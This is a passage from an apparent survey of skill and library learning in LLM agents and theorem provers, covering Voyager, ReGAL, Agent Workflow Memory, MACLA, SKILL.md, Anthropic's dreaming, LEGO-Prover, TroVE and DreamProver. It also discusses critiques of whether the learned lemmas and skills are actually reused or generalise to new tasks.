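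So LILO learned good libraries, but they helped a language model less than they helped a blind search. This may be because, as Grand and colleagues suggest, the solved tasks already in the model's prompt serve as an uncompressed library from which it picks the relevant parts.

### ReGAL: the language model does the refactoring

*REGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) uses a language model instead of a symbolic compressor to find the shared parts. This allows it to work in Python, which is far more common in language models' training data than the small formal language that LILO uses.

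ReGAL starts from tasks that already have working programs, which another language model may have written, so it has no wake phase of its own. It groups similar tasks into batches and shows them to GPT-3.5, easier batches first. The model proposes helper functions and rewrites the programs to use them. ReGAL then runs each rewritten program and compares its result with the original's. A helper enters the library only if it passes this check. When a program fails, the model can try again after seeing the error message.

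Every few batches, ReGAL also revises the library. For example, a `draw_triangle` function with a small size written into it will fail when a task needs a medium triangle. ReGAL shows the model the cases that pass and fail, asks for a better version, and keeps it only if it passes more cases. It deletes functions that keep failing.

Stitch's rewriting can't change what a program does, whereas ReGAL relies on tests that cover only the tasks it is given. Unlike ReGAL, Stitch also has an explicit measure of whether a function is worth having, which is description length. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a function such as `draw_9gon_snowflake` may fit one picture perfectly and be no use for any other. Description length penalizes a function that is used only once, even if it passes a test of correct output.

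The libraries still helped CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, which gained 11.5 percentage points on LOGO graphics, 26.1 on word problems about dates, and 8.1 on a text game about crafting objects. The comparison was reasonable, since the model without the library was given the same number of worked examples. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the library that CodeLlama used, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

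It is unclear why a library helped the language model here but not in LILO. The reason may be Python or the better-tested functions, but neither experiment separates the two.

### One skill's path through Voyager

When an agent works in a game or on a website, its solution is a long record of actions, and it often has no examples with known answers to check against. A skill becomes useful only after the agent has attempted a task, checked the result, extracted the skill, stored it and retrieved it. The agent may also revise it later.

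*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) is an early and influential version of this loop. Its agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 chooses the agent's next task, such as making a stone shovel, based on what the agent owns and has already done.

**Attempt.** GPT-4 writes a program and Voyager runs it. The game reports that the shovel needs two more sticks and that the sticks need two more planks. GPT-4 then changes the program so that it makes planks and sticks first if there are too few. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

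**Check.** A second copy of GPT-4 takes the task and the agent's current state as input and outputs whether the task is complete. This output can be wrong. In one case, it did not count string in the agent's inventory as a sign that the agent had killed a spider.

Voyager does very little extraction. It saves each whole program as a function, such as `craftStoneShovel`, and relies on a prompt that instructs the model to write general, reusable code from the start.

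**Storage.** GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager stores the program under that embedding.

**Retrieval.** For each new task, GPT-3.5 sketches a plan. Voyager finds the five skills whose descriptions are closest to the plan and the current situation, and puts their code in GPT-4's context. GPT-4 can then call those skills in its new program.

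Voyager has no sleep phase and revises a function only before storing it. As Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out, it writes and stores each function based on one task, and doesn't return to revise it in light of other tasks.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. Those agents also lacked Voyager's method of choosing tasks, so comparing Voyager with and without its library is a fairer test of the library. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times. Both versions reached wooden, stone and iron tools in every run, at speeds too similar to tell apart. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs.

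They then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and set four new tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, Voyager completed all 12 attempts. Without it, Voyager completed 11, but more slowly:

| New task | Rounds with library | Rounds without library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two of three attempts) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
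| Compass | 18 | 26 |

This is transfer, although the library mostly saved time on tasks that GPT-4 could do anyway. Other parts of the system mattered a lot. The number of items found fell by 93% when Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen tasks with random ones, and by 73% when they removed the check by the second GPT-4.

### Skills as written procedures

Much of what an agent learns is hard to write as a function. For example, a web page changes between visits, so the agent has to look at it before deciding where to click. Partly for this reason, *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores skills as text and has a language model extract them.

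Suppose an agent has bought dry cat food on Amazon. The language model reads the record and picks out a smaller job that will come up again, searching for a product on Amazon. It replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder `{product-name}`, much as a programmer would replace a fixed value with an argument. The resulting workflow describes the goal and lists the steps, each with a description of the page, the agent's reason for acting and the action it takes.

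The system can learn while it works, without being given correct answers. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the system extracts workflows and adds them to memory before the next task. A wrong judgment can therefore put a bad workflow into memory. The system keeps a separate memory for each website. Each memory is small enough to fit whole in the context, so the system doesn't need a search step like Voyager's.

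On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks with workflows. A similar agent without workflows completed 15.0%, and one with 14 workflows written by people completed 33.0%. The first agent also needed about six steps per task, compared with about eight for the agent without workflows.

Many WebArena tasks are near copies, built from the same template with different details. When Wang, Mao and colleagues kept only one task per template, the agent with workflows completed 33.2% of tasks and the agent without them completed 20.5%. That is an advantage of 12.7 points, down from 20.5 points on the full set of tasks. Some of the original gain probably came from the near copies, although the smaller test also gave the agent fewer tasks to learn from.

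In one case, the agent learned a workflow for finding a place on a map by name, and later reused those steps as the start of a workflow for finding a place's zip code. On the map website overall, the success rate rose over about the first 40 tasks and then levelled off.

### Choosing skills by their record

Voyager chooses skills by how similar their descriptions are to the task, but that similarity doesn't show whether the skills work. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes MACLA, a system that also tracks whether its skills work.

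A language model first cuts records of past tasks into segments and turns each segment into a procedure. A procedure has a goal, the conditions under which it applies, a sequence of actions, and the conditions that should hold afterwards. If a new procedure is very similar to an old one, MACLA merges them. For each procedure, it keeps a count α of successes and a count β of failures, so that α / (α + β) estimates how often the procedure works. It then scores every candidate for the current situation:

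score = Rel · α/(α + β) · R − Risk · β/(α + β) · C + λ · H

Rel is the similarity between the procedure and the situation. Risk is the share of the procedure's past failures that happened in similar situations. R is the reward for success and C is the penalty for failure. H is larger for procedures with a short record, so the last term makes the agent more likely to try them.

For example, with R = 1, C = 0.5 and the last term left out, a procedure that is an excellent match (Rel = 0.9) but has worked only 5 times out of 10, with a Risk of 0.4, scores 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. A looser match (Rel = 0.6) that has worked 9 times out of 10, with a Risk of 0.2, scores 0.54 − 0.01 = 0.53, so MACLA selects it. Ranking by similarity alone would have put the first one ahead. If no procedure scores high enough, the language model acts without one.

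MACLA also revises its skills. Once a procedure has at least three successes and three failures, the language model compares the two groups. It may add a condition that was present only in the successes, repair a missing step, or split the procedure into two versions. When several procedures often succeed in the same order, MACLA joins them into a longer "playbook" with rules for skipping or repeating steps. It deletes procedures that are unreliable, rarely used or long unused.

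Forouzandeh and colleagues tested MACLA on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, using Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model. MACLA condensed 2,851 training records into 187 procedures in under a minute, then scored 90.3% on chores in unfamiliar settings. The same model scored 0% with no training or memory, and 74.7% with the best of the compared methods that changed its weights.

Removing the success counts lowered the result from 90.3% to 81.2%, and removing the playbooks lowered it to 78.4%. Both figures are still above 74.7%, so much of the benefit came from having the procedures at all.

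The method worked less well for writing database queries, where it fell slightly behind the best weight-changing method. A procedure for picking up an object works on a mug or a plate, but a query written for one database often refers to columns that don't exist in another. The agent reused 51% of its procedures when writing queries, compared with 78% in ALFWorld.

### A common file format for skills

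The agents above each store skills in their own way, so one agent's library is little use to another. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a simple format that many agents now share. A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold code, reference documents and templates.

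The format handles retrieval by loading each skill in stages. At the start of a session, the agent sees only each skill's name and description. Agent Skills' *Specification* puts these at about 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) per skill, so a hundred skills take up about 10,000 tokens. If the agent decides a skill is relevant, it reads the instructions, which the *Specification* recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them.

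In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its advice on forms in a separate file, which Claude reads only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a program that lists the fields in a form. Claude can run the program without reading its code.

The model chooses skills by their descriptions, so the wording matters, as it did in LILO. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. A good one lists what the skill can do and which kinds of request should trigger it.

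Agent Skills became an open standard in December 2025 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in October 2026. Jones reports in *Agent Skills* that more than 70 agent platforms support it. In seven months, people listed a million skills on one popular registry and installed them nearly 280 million times. These figures measure distribution, and an agent may never open an installed skill or may do no better after opening it.

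SKILL.md is a way to store and find skills, and its users handle the rest of the loop. The official validation tool checks whether the file follows the format, but not whether the instructions work. According to Jones, people supply the expertise and revise the skills. At one company, when a code review finds a recurring problem that the review skill missed, the engineers update the skill and send it to everyone.

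Anthropic recommends asking Claude to record in a skill what worked and what went wrong during a task. In 2025, it hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

### Anthropic's dreaming

An agent that takes notes during a task has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents this as the basic difficulty of agent memory, and dreaming as part of the answer. Dreaming happens afterward, when the agent's guesses can be compared with what followed.

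In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced dreaming for agents that run on the company's platform. To start a dream, a developer selects the notes and transcripts, chooses a Claude model, and can add general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. A dream takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and its cost is roughly proportional to the total length of the transcripts.

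Developers can read the new store, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. Those who don't want to review each change can let dreaming update the memory automatically. Anthropic still describes the feature as a research preview.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's experiments, lists five jobs a dream can do. It can correct mistakes in the notes, link notes like pages in a wiki, fill gaps left by earlier sessions, organise notes around a particular task, and choose the most valuable notes to load at the start of every session. The set of notes loaded at the start has to stay small, because too much preloaded text makes the model worse at following instructions.

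Dreaming resembles DreamCoder's abstraction phase because it looks across many sessions at once, so it can find a mistake several agents keep making or a method they all arrive at. By contrast, Voyager and the version of Agent Workflow Memory that learns as it works extract each skill from a single task.

The published results are limited. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, told Anthropic that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests, so the agents must have been completing less than 17% of the tasks before. The announcement says the agents remembered workarounds for particular file types, and problems with a few file types could have been blocking many tasks. It doesn't include a task list or exact rates.

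杨 describes a clearer case from the game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles. During a dream, it checked the note against the original session log and corrected the location. Afterwards, it got through that part of the game.

The same report compares how different models take notes in the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one badge, while the much newer Claude Fable 5 kept 9 files and won four. Fable 5 is also a far better model overall, so the comparison can't show how much its tidier notes helped. The comparison also doesn't test dreaming.

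In Dreaming, the model decides what to merge or drop using its own judgement and the developer's instructions, without an explicit compression objective like DreamCoder's. The process does not test the new store on real tasks before the developer adopts it. A person can review the notes, but it is hard to tell from reading a note whether it will help.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, do connect this kind of work to description length. They define the most advanced form of memory as a set of rules *K* drawn from many similar records τ, with the condition

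|K| ≪ Σ |τ|

which means that the rules must be far shorter than the records. This covers only half of DreamCoder's objective. It limits the length of the library but doesn't ask whether the library makes the solutions any shorter, so a single useless note would satisfy it.

A developer could in principle measure the missing half. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the developer could calculate how many bits it takes to encode past solutions with and without the notes in the context. Voyager, Agent Workflow Memory and MACLA don't do this either. They rely on a model's judgement, records of success and failure, or both.

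| System | What it stores | What checks it | What finds the abstractions | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Functions | Running programs on examples | Search for the shortest total code | Yes, in the search network |
| LILO | Functions with names and descriptions | Running programs on examples | Stitch | Not in the language model |
| ReGAL | Python functions and examples of their use | Comparing results with the original programs | Language model | No |
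| Voyager | Whole programs with descriptions | Game feedback and a second copy of GPT-4 | Language model, while solving the task | No |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Written workflows | Language model as judge | Language model | No |
| MACLA | Procedures with success and failure counts | Results in the environment | Language model, plus automatic merging | No |
| SKILL.md | Instructions, with optional code and documents | Format check only | Usually people | No |
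| Claude dreaming | Notes | Past transcripts and optional human review | Language model | No |

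## Are learned lemmas actually reused in theorem proving?

When an agent reads a stored note and then completes a task, it is hard to tell whether the note helped. This is easier to check in formal mathematics, where every step of a proof is written in a language that a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, can verify. The proof assistant accepts or rejects the whole proof, so no language model has to judge whether the task succeeded.

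In theorem proving, the reusable parts are lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones. A proof that relies on a lemma must name it or contain a copy of it, so researchers can count its uses by searching finished proofs.

Papers on two early systems reported gains from growing libraries, but researchers who counted how often library entries were reused found almost no reuse. DreamProver, a newer system, does use its lemmas on new theorems, though it is less clear how much they contribute to its success.

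### LEGO-Prover and its 22,000 lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that turns proofs written in English into Isabelle proofs. The system uses GPT-3.5 and runs two kinds of process, provers and evolvers, in parallel.

A prover breaks the English proof of one problem into small steps and writes statements of lemmas that might help, called requests. It then finds a few similar lemmas in the library, puts them in the model's context, and has the model write a complete Isabelle proof. Isabelle checks the proof, and any step that fails is retried with a set of standard proof methods. Lemmas that pass go into the library, and the statements of those that fail are added to the list of requests.

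The evolvers improve the library. Some try to prove the requests, and others rewrite existing lemmas to make them more general, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables. The evolvers do the work of a sleep phase, although they run at the same time as the wake phase.

The benchmark was miniF2F, 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions, split evenly into validation and test sets. With English proofs written by people and 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 55.3% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems. The best earlier system had solved 48.0% and 45.5%. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, and the evolvers wrote about nine tenths of them.

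With 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 50.4% of the validation problems with its lemma library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems. A manual check of 135 solved problems found that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them. In about half of those cases, the model copied a lemma into its proof, and in the other half it wrote a new lemma by imitating a retrieved one.

But these figures don't show that any lemma helped with more than one problem. LEGO-Prover returns to each unsolved problem many times, so it can write a lemma on one attempt and use it on a later attempt at the same problem. That lemma is then a step in one proof, and like any single-use abstraction, it doesn't save enough to justify storing it.

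### TroVE's Python functions

In *TroVE*, Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024) tried a similar idea with Python programs instead of formal proofs. Their system answers questions about mathematics, tables and images by writing a program and running it. It has no proof assistant and no answer key, so it chooses its answers by vote.

For each question, CodeLlama-7B writes 15 programs. TroVE instructs it to use a library function in five of them, create a new function in another five, and ignore the library in the rest. TroVE picks the most common answer and, in a tie, the simplest program. If that program contains a new function, TroVE adds the function to the library.

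After every 200 questions, TroVE deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀ *n* times, where *n* is the number of questions so far. After 1,000 questions the threshold is 1.5, so TroVE deletes any function used only once.

On MATH, a collection of competition questions, TroVE averaged 20% accuracy over seven subjects, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. It also did better on questions about tables and images, with accuracy rising from 37% to 44% on those about photographs.

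### Counting the reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs released by LEGO-Prover's developers. The logs cover the successful attempts in four runs, which produced 495 solutions. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, only 1,233 had been in the model's context during those attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

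The model might have changed a lemma slightly while copying it, so they also searched for lemma names. Six lemma names appeared in two solutions, and again none appeared in three.

Lemmas could still have helped in ways this count doesn't capture, such as by serving as examples to imitate or as material for the evolvers. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass between problems. In two trials on 12 problems using GPT-4o-mini, this version solved one problem fewer than the original. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and 12 problems provided little material for the shared library.

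They found even less reuse in TroVE. After a full run on MATH, its libraries held 15 functions, all in three of the seven subjects. Only two were reused in correct answers, `is_perfect_square` once and `is_prime` twice, across 3,201 questions. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but kept it at 15 programs per question, its accuracy in number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

They proposed two other explanations for the gains. In LEGO-Prover, the likely cause is self-correction. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, an evolver tries to prove it again, and the next attempt at the same problem can use the result. The system can therefore improve by retrying a failed step, without using anything it learned from other problems.

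In TroVE, the likely cause is self-consistency, which means taking the most common of several answers. If each program a model writes has a 30% chance of being right, and the errors are spread over many different wrong answers, the most common answer among 15 programs will usually be right.

The choice of tasks may also affect reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH questions are too varied for a learned library to be useful, and that Python's existing libraries already cover what the questions have in common. If so, the same systems might reuse more of what they learn on better-suited problems.

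### Do the lemmas help as examples?

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) re-evaluated LEGO-Prover with three newer models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared in more than one proof. One lemma's name appeared in two proofs, but one of those uses was in a faulty step that the automatic repair then replaced. The other two models reused no lemmas, either word for word or by name.

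This time they also measured what they call soft use, in which the model copies a lemma with changes. The score is the share of the lemma's words that you would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear, in order, in the proof. Extra words in between don't count, because a lemma is normally only one part of a proof. If 15 of a lemma's 20 words appear in the right order, the score is 5 out of 20, or 25%. A score of zero means that every word appears in order.

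Isabelle proofs share many stock phrases, so some lemmas will closely match a solution by chance. To allow for this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared the lemmas retrieved for each problem with others that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved for it. More of the retrieved lemmas closely matched at least one solution, so the model did draw on them. But the retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to closely match two different solutions.

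Retrieval partly explains the lack of reuse. For some problems, LEGO-Prover retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another solved problem, so reuse was impossible however good the library was.

The score could miss looser kinds of borrowing. In one of LEGO-Prover's examples, a lemma about the product 4 × 8 × … × 4*n* served as a model for a lemma about a product of fractions. Both proofs use induction on *n*, and a count of matching words captures only part of that similarity. Still, the 2025 result makes it unlikely that lemmas often served as starting points for several proofs.

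### What happens at equal cost?

If LEGO-Prover hardly ever reused its library, something else must have raised its scores, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argue that it was extra computation. They compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, an older method that has no library and translates the English proof straight into Isabelle. Comparisons usually give both systems the same number of attempts, but one LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini, mainly because of the evolvers and the extra planning.

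These are the shares of miniF2F test problems solved, averaged over three runs. Because of the cost, the larger models were run on only a random subset of the test set.

| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
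| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two larger models, LEGO-Prover's lead disappears when costs are equal. The samples are small, about 24 problems (a tenth of the test set), but the GPT-4o-mini result covers all 244.

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover had as few as four attempts per problem, which may be too few for a library to become useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also matched costs by giving Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, rather than giving LEGO-Prover fewer. With both GPT-4o models, Draft-Sketch-Prove matched or beat LEGO-Prover as the budget grew. They couldn't afford to extend the o3-mini run far enough to tell whether the same was true for that model.

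The same problem affects LEGO-Prover's own test of its library. The version without a library also had no evolvers, which made up eight of every 11 processes in the full system. The eight-problem gap is therefore between two systems with very different budgets.

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found a similar mismatch in TroVE's results. The version without a library had apparently written only one program per question, so it couldn't use voting. When they let it write 15 programs and vote, its accuracy rose from 12% to 24%, compared with 22% for their rerun of TroVE.

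They then corrected a mistake in TroVE's code, which had picked a winner from each group of five programs and chosen among the three winners, throwing away most of the votes. Taking a single vote among all 15 programs raised TroVE to 25%, a lead of one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

Better selection would have helped far more than the library did. In 43% of cases, at least one of the 15 programs written without a library was correct, but voting picked a correct one only 24% of the time. Sesterhenn and colleagues tested only CodeLlama-7B, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

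### How DreamProver learns its lemmas

*DreamProver* cites the 2025 critique and responds by counting how often its own learned lemmas are reused. Xujie Si, who co-wrote both critiques, is one of DreamProver's two senior authors, so the system was designed with the objection in mind, but its results are not an independent check.

DreamProver works in Lean and learns a separate library for each area of mathematics. For inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, it starts with an empty library and 100 training theorems per area and runs five cycles.

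In DreamProver's wake phase, a language model tries to prove each theorem directly, with the whole library in its context. If it succeeds, the theorem becomes input to the sleep phase. If it fails, the model writes a sketch, a proof with gaps. Each gap becomes a smaller theorem, and DreamProver checks that together they would complete the proof. It then tries to prove them in the same way, and can split a theorem up to three levels deep.

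The smaller theorems are usually too specific to reuse, and the sleep phase tries to turn them into general lemmas in four steps:

1. **Clustering.** The model describes each theorem in English, including its topic, its difficulty and any well-known results that would help to prove it. DreamProver groups theorems with similar descriptions.
2. **Abstraction.** The model reads each group and proposes general lemmas that would help to prove its members. DreamProver keeps a lemma only if its logical structure resembles that of at least one theorem in the group.
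3. **Verification.** DreamProver discards lemmas that nearly duplicate others in the library, and tries to prove the rest in Lean.
4. **Forgetting.** When the library is full, DreamProver deletes the lemmas it has used least.

The final libraries hold 39 to 75 lemmas in these three areas. They are small enough to fit in the model's context, so DreamProver avoids the retrieval step that limited LEGO-Prover. Many of the lemmas are classical results. The library for inequalities, for instance, includes Nesbitt's inequality, *a*/(*b* + *c*) + *b*/(*c* + *a*) + *c*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ 3/2 for positive *a*, *b* and *c*.

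### How often DreamProver reuses them

The main comparison is with Hilbert, an agent that also splits theorems into smaller ones but keeps nothing from one theorem to the next. These are the results on held-out theorems with GPT-5.3-Codex as the base model:

| | Inequalities | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test theorems | 154 | 106 | 43 |
| Solved by Hilbert | 89 | 16 | 17 |
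| Solved by DreamProver | 104 | 37 | 26 |
| Library lemmas used in test proofs | 35 of 41 | 29 of 75 | 19 of 39 |
| Total uses of those lemmas | 93 | 37 | 23 |
| DreamProver proofs that use a library lemma | 71 of 104 | 29 of 37 | 18 of 26 |

DreamProver also beat Hilbert in all three areas with two other base models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Of the 155 lemmas, 83 appear in test proofs, and 118 of the 167 test proofs use at least one. Every lemma came from the training theorems, so each time one appears in a test proof, it is being reused on a new task. LEGO-Prover and TroVE did not show comparable reuse.

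There is less reuse by the standard of the two critiques, which counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two solutions. In inequalities, each lemma that was used appears 2.7 times on average. In number theory, 29 lemmas account for 37 uses, so at least 21 of them appear only once. In combinatorics, at least 15 of the 19 appear only once. These counts cover only the test theorems, and the lemmas may have had other uses during training.

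*DreamProver* also covers plane geometry and machine-learning theory, where Lean's main library, mathlib, lacks the specialised results. With GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver solved 14 of 29 competition problems in geometry, while the model alone solved one, with 32 attempts at each problem. In machine-learning theory, DreamProver solved 95 of 122 problems and the model alone solved 59. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learned library, because the model alone also lacked DreamProver's method of splitting theorems.

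The training and test theorems about machine-learning theory came from the same two collections of Lean proofs, so some test theorems are probably closely related to training theorems. One test theorem about gradient descent, a standard way of training models, follows almost immediately from a library lemma that states the same inequality in general form.

### How much does the library add?

For inequalities only, DreamProver's developers removed parts of the system and counted the theorems it still solved:

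| Version | Solved, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Full system, five cycles | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without clustering | 53 |
| One pass, with lemma retrieval like LEGO-Prover's | 61 |
| No library | 55 |

This comparison is better evidence for the library than LEGO-Prover's own test. Both the full system and the version without a library can split theorems and correct errors at test time, and the library accounts for the 49-theorem difference between them.

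The test also supports the earlier critique. A library in LEGO-Prover's style raised the number of theorems proved by only six, and an unclustered one didn't raise it at all. All five versions were tested on the same theorems, so the subject alone can't explain why DreamProver's lemmas helped more. The selection and generalisation in the sleep phase seem to matter. DreamProver proved 28 more theorems with repeated cycles than with a single pass, but it also used more computation. Comparing one cycle with five also can't show whether the gains grow or shrink from cycle to cycle.

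However, DreamProver without a library is a weak baseline. It solved 55 inequalities, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex alone, which solved 56 with 32 attempts per problem. Hilbert solved 89 without learning anything from other theorems. DreamProver with its library therefore leads the best alternative using the same base model by 15 theorems, compared with a lead of 49 over DreamProver without one. A library may partly make up for a simple proof search, and it could add less to a stronger one. Giving Hilbert the same library would show how much.

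DreamProver's gain over Hilbert was proportionally largest in number theory, where it solved more than twice as many theorems. The paper reports no results for DreamProver without its library in number theory or combinatorics, so other differences between the two systems could explain some of the gain. For instance, Hilbert ran with a lower limit on splitting than its default, to control its cost.

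### Do the savings include the cost of learning?

*DreamProver* reports that its system used an average of 48% fewer output tokens per test theorem than Hilbert, not counting the tokens used to build the library. The figures in the paper's appendix imply smaller reductions of 30% in inequalities, 42% in number theory and 45% in combinatorics.

The appendix lists the training cost separately, so it is possible to add it back. In inequalities, Hilbert used 0.73 units of output per theorem. DreamProver used 0.51 per test theorem, plus 0.29 for each of the 100 training theorems. Over 154 test theorems, the totals are

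Hilbert: 154 × 0.73 ≈ 112

DreamProver: 154 × 0.51 + 100 × 0.29 ≈ 108

so the saving shrinks to about 4%. In number theory it is about 6%. In combinatorics, where there were only 43 test theorems to share the cost, DreamProver used about 43% more than Hilbert.

Building the library takes a fixed amount of resources, so the amount per theorem falls as the library is used on more theorems. At these rates, the library saves as much as it took to build after about 130 inequalities, 90 theorems in number theory or 85 in combinatorics.

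In two of the three areas, DreamProver solved more theorems than Hilbert with about the same total output, including training. This largely answers the objection about unequal budgets. But output tokens are an imperfect measure of cost. They exclude input, and DreamProver's library is part of the input in every proof attempt. Hilbert also does some of its work with Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that is probably cheaper per token than GPT-5.3-Codex.

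### Did the proofs need the lemmas?

A lemma can appear in a proof that the system would have found without it. The inequality results give a rough estimate of how often this happens. The full system produced 104 proofs, 33 of which used no library lemma. The version without a library proved 55 theorems. If the full system also proved those 55, it used a library lemma for at least 22 of them (55 − 33) that it could have proved without one, which is almost a third of the 71 proofs that use the library.

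Some learned lemmas also duplicate existing ones. DreamProver's libraries include Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients and the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Both are already in mathlib, so a version of DreamProver without a learned library could cite them too. In such cases, the learned library helps mainly by showing the model a relevant result, which can be useful but is a smaller achievement than discovering a new lemma.

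A researcher could find out which lemmas matter by deleting one at a time and rerunning the prover on the theorems whose proofs cite it, with several runs per theorem to allow for chance. *DreamProver* reports no such test, and its tables include no measure of variation between runs.

Some of the lemmas in the appendix are also false as printed. One, a version of Dirichlet's theorem, states that if *a* and *n* have no common factor, then infinitely many primes are congruent to *a* modulo *n*. In Lean, *a* = 1 and *n* = 0 meet the condition, but the only number congruent to 1 modulo 0 is 1 itself, which isn't prime. Another lemma gives a formula for the number of ways to write *n* as a sum of *k* positive whole numbers. For *n* = 0 and *k* = 1 there are no ways, but the formula gives 1.

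These two errors are harmless in the printed examples, which apply the lemmas to ordinary values. A third lemma, about the order of sets of equal size, has a more serious error. It states that if one set comes no later than another, their complements come in the opposite order. As written in Lean, the comparison counts {1, 3} as no later than {1, 2} because both start with 1. But among the numbers 1 to 6, the complement of {1, 2} starts with 3 and the complement of {1, 3} starts with 2, so the conclusion fails. The same sets are a counterexample to the test theorem that DreamProver uses this lemma to prove.

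Lean can't prove a false statement, so either the appendix differs from the code Lean checked, or DreamProver's verification step let some unproved lemmas into the library. Running Lean on every finished proof, with the full proofs of its lemmas included, would show how many reported solutions are valid.

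## Do learned skills help on tasks the agent has not seen?

DreamProver used its lemmas to prove theorems it had not trained on, but those theorems came from the same areas of mathematics as the training theorems. A gain on held-out tasks is stronger evidence that skills transfer when those tasks differ more from the training tasks.

The unseen tasks closest to the agent's experience are new instances of a kind of task it knows. For example, the club secretary's agent has counted the sign-ups for one event and now counts them for another. Harder combinations of known tasks are further from its experience. An agent that has compared lists and written emails might have to find everyone who signed up without paying and send each of them a reminder. New kinds of task are the furthest, such as planning the seating in the hall when the agent has only worked on lists of people.

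### How much of a gain carries over to new instances?

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared six methods of writing a skill on six benchmarks. With one method, the model writes the skill once and never changes it. With the other five, the agent practises on training tasks and the method rewrites the skill after each round, for up to 20 rounds. Every method used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), agent and tasks, and had to freeze its skill before the test so the agent couldn't keep learning from the test tasks.

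Let a(*s*) be the agent's success rate with skill *s*, and a(∅) its success rate with no skill. In percentage points,

training gain = a(*s*) − a(∅) on the training tasks

test gain = a(*s*) − a(∅) on the test tasks

retention = test gain − training gain

If retention is zero or more, the whole gain carried over. Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it helped on the training tasks but has negative retention.

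Test tasks may be harder than training tasks, so we can account for this by comparing the agent's scores with and without the skill on each set. On SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits spreadsheets, the agent without a skill completed 42.5% of the training tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks. A method called SkillOpt raised these figures to 67.5% and 40.0%. The gain was 25 points on the training tasks and 12.5 points on the test tasks, so half of it carried over.

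Across six methods and six benchmarks, the learned skill improved the training score in 21 of 36 cases. Of those 21 skills, 5 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Averaging the published scores for the 21 gives a gain of 8.4 points in training and 4.5 on the test tasks, so roughly half of the training gain carried over to new tasks.

| Benchmark | What is new in the test tasks | Skills that improved in training | Their average training gain | Their average test gain |
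|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Spreadsheets | 6 of 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Code repositories | 6 of 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench (clinicians' questions) | Medical specialties | 6 of 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
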